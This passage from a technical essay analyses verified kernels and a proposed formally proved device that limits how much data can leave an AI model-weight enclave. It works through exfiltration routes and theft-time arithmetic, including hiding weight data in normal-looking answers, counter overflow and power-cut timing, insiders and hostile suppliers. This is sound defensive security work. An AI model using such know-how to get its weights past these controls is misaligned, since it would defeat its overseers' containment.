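| Vulnerability analysis | Excludes many kinds of fault in the verified code | Strengthened, because evaluators can concentrate on what is left |
| Functional testing | Nothing directly | Untouched |
| Guidance, delivery and development security | Nothing | Untouched |

The design row is less favourable to seL4 than it looks, because EAL6 and EAL7 also require a modular, layered and simple internal structure. seL4 is small, but adding one new kind of capability broke facts that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. This suggests that its parts depend heavily on one another, and an evaluator might object to that even though the code is proved correct.

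Proved code still needs testing, because running the tests on the actual board also exercises the start-up code, the assembly code and the processor, which the proof assumes are correct. EAL7 does not exempt proved code from testing, and evaluators have to repeat all the developer's tests, although many of them will add little to what the proof has already established about the C code.

Under the Common Criteria requirements for guidance, evaluators must consider whether someone could use the product insecurely while reasonably believing it to be secure. Proofs can make this problem worse, because a customer may read that seL4 is verified and then enable an unverified option, believing the system is still secure. The manual must warn against this, and its instructions must be simple enough for people to follow.

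Delivery matters for a similar reason, since no theorem shows that the customer received the verified kernel. A signature lets the customer detect a substituted kernel, unless the attacker also supplied the key used to check the signature.

In vulnerability analysis, a proof mainly changes where evaluators look. They could spend less time searching seL4's C code for buffer overflows and more on timing channels, devices with direct memory access, and the assumptions about assembly code that have already turned out to be false. An evaluator who skipped penetration testing would lose the best chance of finding such problems.

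Evaluators must also consider how the kernel and the guard work together. The Common Criteria include "composed assurance packages" for products made from separately certified components. Evaluators using these packages consider attackers only up to the Enhanced-Basic level, the same as for EAL4, because they have less design information. A kernel and a guard that each reached EAL7 would therefore have a much lower rated resistance to attack in combination. atsec also lists a newer vulnerability assessment for composite products, which covers flaws in the combination in its intended environment.

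The supplier of a cross-domain system could instead submit the kernel, guard, configuration and hardware as a single product. The evaluators would then see the complete design, and the kind of whole-system theorem that Andronick, Klein and Murray worked towards could serve as evidence. This would cost more than reusing two existing certificates, and a change to any part could require a new evaluation.

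## Could a proved device control what leaves a model-weight enclave?

At least one AI company already limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights, and a draft security standard calls for hardware that enforces such a limit. Engineers could prove that a small device keeps to the limit. The proof would be simpler than one about a military guard but would guarantee less.

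### What developers and standard writers ask for

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 ways to attack weights and defines five security levels. Systems at level 1 can stop amateurs, and those at level 5 should withstand a state that has made the theft a top priority.

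Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists them among more than 100 new controls and singles them out as experimental. The limits are meant to exploit the size of the weights, since a thief has to move so much data that the traffic stands out and security staff can block it. Anthropic hopes to lower the limits until even an attacker who controls much of its network would struggle to finish before someone noticed. The public announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, calls the limits preliminary. Neither document gives a figure or explains whether hardware or software enforces the limits.

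Anthropic also expected that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a February 2026 plan to simulate such a network on a small scale, with "green lines" for limited remote connections. A green line would need something like an egress device. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had run real workloads in prototype isolated environments to measure the lost productivity, though without matching physical security. It planned to move some inference systems, which run a trained model to produce answers, into isolated environments soon.

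*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed requirements. It is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to defend against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft puts weights in "Weight Enclaves" inside a larger network that is cut off from the internet. Hardware must cap the data leaving each enclave, so that extracting the weights would take too long to be useful even if nobody noticed the attempt. The draft does not specify the size of the cap.

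The requirement for the cap specifies hardware but not a proof. The draft reprints commentary from NIST, the US standards agency, that links preventing such leaks with cross-domain systems and guards. The draft also suggests verification for a different part of the enclave, the AI chips, where companies could run only programs verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. MITRE, a US research organisation, recommends something closer to the designs in earlier sections, with a verified microkernel, verified code in the partitions and verified parsers on the channels between them, but its advice is for embedded devices in general.

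### A theorem about quantity

The track guard works because the secret is a separate field that the guard can delete. An AI model's answer has no such field, because the model computes every word from its weights. If two enclaves hold different weights, they give different answers to the same question, so a device proved to satisfy noninterference could not release any answers. Intransitive noninterference would permit them, but only by leaving the guard's behaviour unrestricted.

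A filter cannot solve this by recognising stolen weights. An attacker who controls the enclave can encrypt a piece of the weights and encode it in the choice of words in a normal-looking answer. The useful theorem therefore concerns how much leaves, whatever it means. If a device counts the bits it sends each calendar day and stops at a limit L, the theorem is

```
bits sent in any period of d × 24 hours  ≤  (d + 1) × L
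```

The extra day is included because the period may start partway through a day. An attacker can send a full day's allowance just before midnight and another just after.

Someone who receives k bits can distinguish at most 2^k possible secrets, however the sender encodes them. The limit therefore covers hidden data too, provided message timing carries no extra information. The device can ensure this by sending blocks of equal size on a fixed schedule and filling unused blocks with zeros.

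This theorem is easier to prove than confidentiality. It describes single runs of the device, so engineers can prove it as an invariant, and refinement preserves it down to the code or circuit. It also holds even if all the software in the enclave is hostile. The policy is one number, so it is easier to get right than a list of fields and formats.

### How long a theft would take

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. If S is their size in bits, c the factor by which the thief can compress them, n the number of egress devices the thief can use, and r the rate of each device, the theft takes

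```
time = S / (c × n × r)
```

If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief can often compress the model to a quarter of its size by rounding the weights to 4 bits, and the result is still usable, though slightly worse. The number of devices matters when several enclaves hold the same model, because an attacker who controls all the enclaves can send a different part of the model through each device.

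| Rate of each device | One device | One device, weights compressed to a quarter | Ten devices | Ten devices, weights compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Gbit/s | 1.9 hours | 28 minutes | 11 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days | 9 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 kbit/s | 250 years | 63 years | 25 years | 6 years |

The top row uses the speed of the hardware guard that Hardin and Slind designed. A proof that such a guard parses every message correctly would do almost nothing to protect weights unless the guard also limited how much data could leave.

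A developer can use the formula in reverse to set a limit on output. For a theft of compressed weights to take a year, all the devices together can send at most 2 trillion bits in 365 days, which is 685 megabytes a day or an average of 63 kbit/s.

Anthropic's approach needs to delay a theft only until someone notices it, so whether a year is necessary depends on how quickly that happens. Detection can be slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, and copying weights would probably trigger different alarms, but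 a theft that went unnoticed for several weeks could succeed at 1 Mbit/s with compression.

The formula also shows that a slow timing channel endangers encryption keys far more than bulk weights. At 2.5 bits per second, the leak that remained in one protected Intel cache could carry a key in minutes but would need about 100,000 years to carry a terabyte. Under the SL5 draft, any transfer too large for the cap travels on encrypted disks. A thief who copies one of those disks needs only the key to read it, so the key has to stay in hardware that the enclave's software cannot read. The draft requires AI chips to have such storage.

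Research ideas are another secret that takes little data to describe. At 1 kbit/s, a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method gets out in 80 seconds. RAND points out in a 2026 report that insights into how to build models can leak through conversations or visible screens.

### Comparing the limit with real traffic

The SL5 cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls where this is not the case. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about four bytes in English. The following examples use invented but plausible amounts of traffic.

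| Use of the model | Tokens leaving per day | Average rate | Time in which a terabyte could leave at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public service: 100 million users, 5,000 tokens each | 500 billion | 185 Mbit/s | 12 hours |
| Automated research: 10,000 AI agents, each writing 20 tokens a second | 17 billion | 6.4 Mbit/s | 14 days |
| The same agents, with nine-tenths of their text kept inside | 1.7 billion | 640 kbit/s | 145 days |
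| Human researchers: 1,000 people, 100,000 tokens each | 100 million | 37 kbit/s | 6.8 years |

Compression would divide the last column by four. The hardware guard is fast enough for every row. But the public service has to send out twice the size of its weights every day, so any cap that allows this traffic would also allow a theft. A model ten times as large would only extend the 12 hours to five days. For a service like this, limits on outgoing data can help staff notice unusual traffic, but they cannot bound the loss.

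The SL5 draft forbids connections from its network to the outside, which avoids the problem but also rules out serving customers over the internet. Its main use case is a company close to automating AI research, where Thiergart and colleagues expect more of a model's value to come from internal work. The second row of the table is still a problem, because the draft runs the agents' experiments outside the enclave, so all the code they write for those experiments has to cross the boundary.

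Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this traffic. The enclave can delete the model's written reasoning and send only the answer, or combine many results into a summary. The model can also write a short plan and leave the detailed coding to a weaker model outside. Measures like these could reduce the traffic to the level in the third row. Only the traffic in the fourth row fits within 63 kbit/s, the rate at which a theft would take a year.

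### A device in five parts

The egress device sits between a Weight Enclave and the rest of the company's isolated network. Prompts and code enter through a one-way link. Outgoing messages pass through a parser and then a counter, the last part before the outgoing cable. An audit log records what leaves, and a control unit sets the limit.

| Part | Property to prove | Closest existing work | Where to build it |
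|---|---|---|---|
| One-way import | Nothing the enclave does can change the signal on the incoming link | Data diodes; seL4's experimental one-way links | Optical hardware |
| Message parser | Accepts exactly the messages in the written format | CakeML filters proved down to machine code; EverParse parsers | Chip logic for fixed formats; software on a verified kernel for nested ones |
| Byte counter | Never sends more than L bits between two resets | The EverParse gate that refuses requests above a set count | Chip logic |
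| Audit log | Every message sent and every change of limit has a permanent entry | Turnstile's separate audit partition | Software on a verified kernel |
| Limit control | The limit changes only if two authorised people sign the same value, and never exceeds a fixed ceiling | The component on seL4 that checked commands to DARPA's quadcopter | Software on a verified kernel, with the ceiling in chip logic |

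An ordinary data diode is enough for the import link. New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency, the GCSB, notes in its security manual that a diode requires separate paths for incoming and outgoing data. That suits this device, because engineers can then analyse the outgoing path alone. Requesting a lost message again would use some of the outgoing allowance, so the sender should add enough redundancy to repair most errors. Ordinary internet software could work over such a link if it uses UDP, a protocol without acknowledgements. At the seL4 Foundation's 2026 summit, Alain Kägi of Lewis & Clark College described a C implementation of UDP that his group had proved correct in Isabelle/HOL.

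A diode does not stop a malicious prompt or program from entering. The SL5 draft requires companies to screen incoming data in a separate staging area, but acknowledges that the best available screening fails against sophisticated attackers. The outgoing path therefore has to limit what leaves even when the attacker controls everything in the enclave.

The parser protects the computers that receive the answers and removes header fields that the enclave could fill with arbitrary data. The limit does not depend on trusting the parser, because the counter comes after it and counts every bit. A broken or hostile parser can send garbage, but no more than L bits of it. The company can therefore change the message format without changing the proof of the limit.

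### What a proof would find in the counter

The counter's main rule fits in three lines:

```
if used + size ≤ limit
  then store used + size as the new value of used; send the message
  else discard the message
```

The invariant is that the bits sent since the last reset never exceed `used`, and `used` never exceeds `limit`. The proof covers every event that can change these values: a message that fits, a message that does not, the daily reset, a power failure and a change of limit.

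The counter stores the new total before it sends the message, so if the power fails between the two steps, the company loses only a little of its allowance. If the counter sent the message first, an attacker who cut the power at the right moment would get a message out without it being counted. The total must also be kept in permanent memory, or restarting the device would restore the full allowance. The clock that triggers the reset must be inside the device for the same reason.

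Changing the limit can break the invariant as written. If the device has sent 400 megabytes and two managers lower the limit to 300, `used` exceeds `limit`. The engineer proving this case would have to decide what the company wants, for example that the device stops sending until the next day, and restate the invariant to match.

The running total can also overflow. A 32-bit register holds numbers up to 4,294,967,295, which is less than the 5.5 billion bits in the one-year limit. If an engineer uses one for `used`, the total returns to zero after about 537 megabytes and never reaches the limit, so the device sends without restriction. A tester would probably lower the limit to a few megabytes to save time, and so miss this. An attempt to prove the device correct for all limits would fail, revealing the error.

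The counter should be a separate circuit, without a processor, cache or operating system. No programs would share its hardware, so it would not have to wait for seL4's unfinished work on timing channels. Its state is a few numbers, so its proof should be far smaller than any of the kernel proofs.

### The log and the limit

At 685 megabytes a day, the device sends 250 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. The log can therefore hold a copy of everything that left the enclave, and reviewers who later suspect a leak can search all of it. If the log is full or broken, the device must stop sending. The partition that keeps the log must have no connection to the outgoing cable, or it could let data bypass the counter, like the auditor in Alves-Foss and Taylor's counterexample.

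Anthropic already uses two-party control for access to weights. An employee has to present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. The SL5 draft goes further for operations on weights, requiring at least one of the two people to belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Both ideas suit changes to the limit. A temporary increase should expire automatically, and the control software should check that two different people have signed the same limit and expiry time.

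The control software is more complicated than the counter because it has to handle cryptography, lists of authorised staff and lost keys. A verified kernel can keep a fault in the log or the management screen from reaching the program that checks signatures. If that program fails, the ceiling limits the damage. Engineers would set the ceiling in the chip, so raising it would require opening a sealed box.

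### Data hidden in permitted answers

An attacker can hide data in answers that the device is supposed to pass, but the limit is set as if every outgoing bit were stolen, so better hiding does not help the attacker send more.

A company could reduce the hidden amount further by checking where the answers come from. Anthropic has built a prototype of "inference verification", which runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. It is meant to detect attackers who tamper with a model, but it might also expose a hijacked server that replaced an answer with a piece of the weights. The checker needs the weights, so it has to run inside the enclave, where an attacker may be able to corrupt it. For that reason, it would be useful in addition to the limit but should not replace it.

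The objection is stronger when the answers are valuable. A competitor can train an imitation of a model on its outputs, and the SL5 draft lists outputs among the assets to protect for this reason. A limit reduces how many answers a thief can collect, but a few hundred megabytes of well-chosen ones could still be worth stealing. The contractors who misused Anthropic's models needed only ordinary answers, all of which a byte counter would have let through.

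### Cables, radios and disks

The theorem covers only one device, and a thief may take the weights out by another route. A forgotten network cable running at 1 Gbit/s could carry them out in 2.2 hours. Data centres have many connections that people rarely think of as exits, such as those for monitoring, cooling and remote repair. Anthropic reports that introducing its limits forced it to understand how data was leaving its internal systems. This suggests that listing every exit is a large part of the work, and a proof about the device does not help with that.

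Radio and electrical leaks are less of a threat to the weights. An accidental signal, such as a pattern in a computer's power use, is likely to be slow, and at 1 kbit/s it would take centuries to leak the weights. Like timing channels, such signals mainly threaten keys. A transmitter hidden in the building could be fast, however, so the SL5 draft bans wireless equipment and requires radio shielding.

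Disks are a much greater danger. A terabyte fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, which a thief can take out of the enclave in minutes. The draft therefore requires double doors that admit one person at a time and always at least two authorised people in the room. Encryption is a stronger defence if only the AI chips can decrypt the weights, because a stolen disk is then useless. Current chips do not fully provide this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of the protection, and chip makers' security guarantees do not cover physical attacks.

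All of this assumes the weights are only in the enclave. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to decline. While such copies exist, someone could steal the weights without passing them through the egress device.

### Insiders, updates and suppliers

The people who can raise the limit are natural targets for bribery or blackmail. Anthropic's 2025 standard covered only "basic" insiders. It excluded anyone with continuing access to systems that process weights, or the right to request temporary access, and these are probably the people who would have to manage an egress device. It also excluded states that target the company specifically. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes whether the company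 meets even this standard.

Two-person control helps against one dishonest employee but not against two who cooperate. The fixed ceiling helps in both cases because no signature can authorize a higher rate. If normal work needs 40 kbit/s and the ceiling is 63 kbit/s, two conspirators can speed up a theft by about half, and doing so leaves an entry in the log. They could still bypass the device by connecting another cable or carrying out a disk. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for level 5 without government help.

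Updates create a similar risk, because whoever can replace the device's software can remove the limit. The counter should have no way to accept updates. If it needs a correction, two people can replace the chip and check the seal on the new one. The parser will change more often, as the company adds new kinds of message, but an update to it cannot affect the limit. Each new version of the control software needs signatures from two people and a fresh run of its proofs.

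A dishonest supplier could build a counter that stops counting when it detects a secret pattern. The remedy, as with guards, is to put two counters from different makers in series. The SL5 draft already requires this for devices that encrypt links between buildings. The limit then fails only if both makers rigged their counters or bought the same faulty chip. Two counters cost more, but each is a simple product that evaluators could examine without studying the whole enclave.

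### Would a slow cable do as well?

A developer could connect the enclave through a line that physically runs at 64 kbit/s instead of using the counter. It can carry at most 691 megabytes a day, so compressed weights would take almost a year to leave. The line needs no clock for daily resets, no stored total and no software. An engineer can check its speed with a frequency meter, and no arithmetic error can disable the limit.

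For a fixed limit, the slow line is nearly as good as the proved device and would be available much sooner. A proof is most useful when the limit has to vary. If researchers use the model for eight hours a day, two-thirds of the slow line's daily allowance goes unused. A counter could release the same daily total during working hours at 190 kbit/s, but it relies on a stored total, a clock and control software, all of which can fail in ways that tests may miss.

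The slow line and a proved counter also work well together. The line can cap output at 190 kbit/s while the counter enforces a lower daily total. If the counter fails completely, a thief with compressed weights still needs about four months. With a 1 Gbit/s cable instead of the slow line, the same failure would allow the theft in about half an hour.
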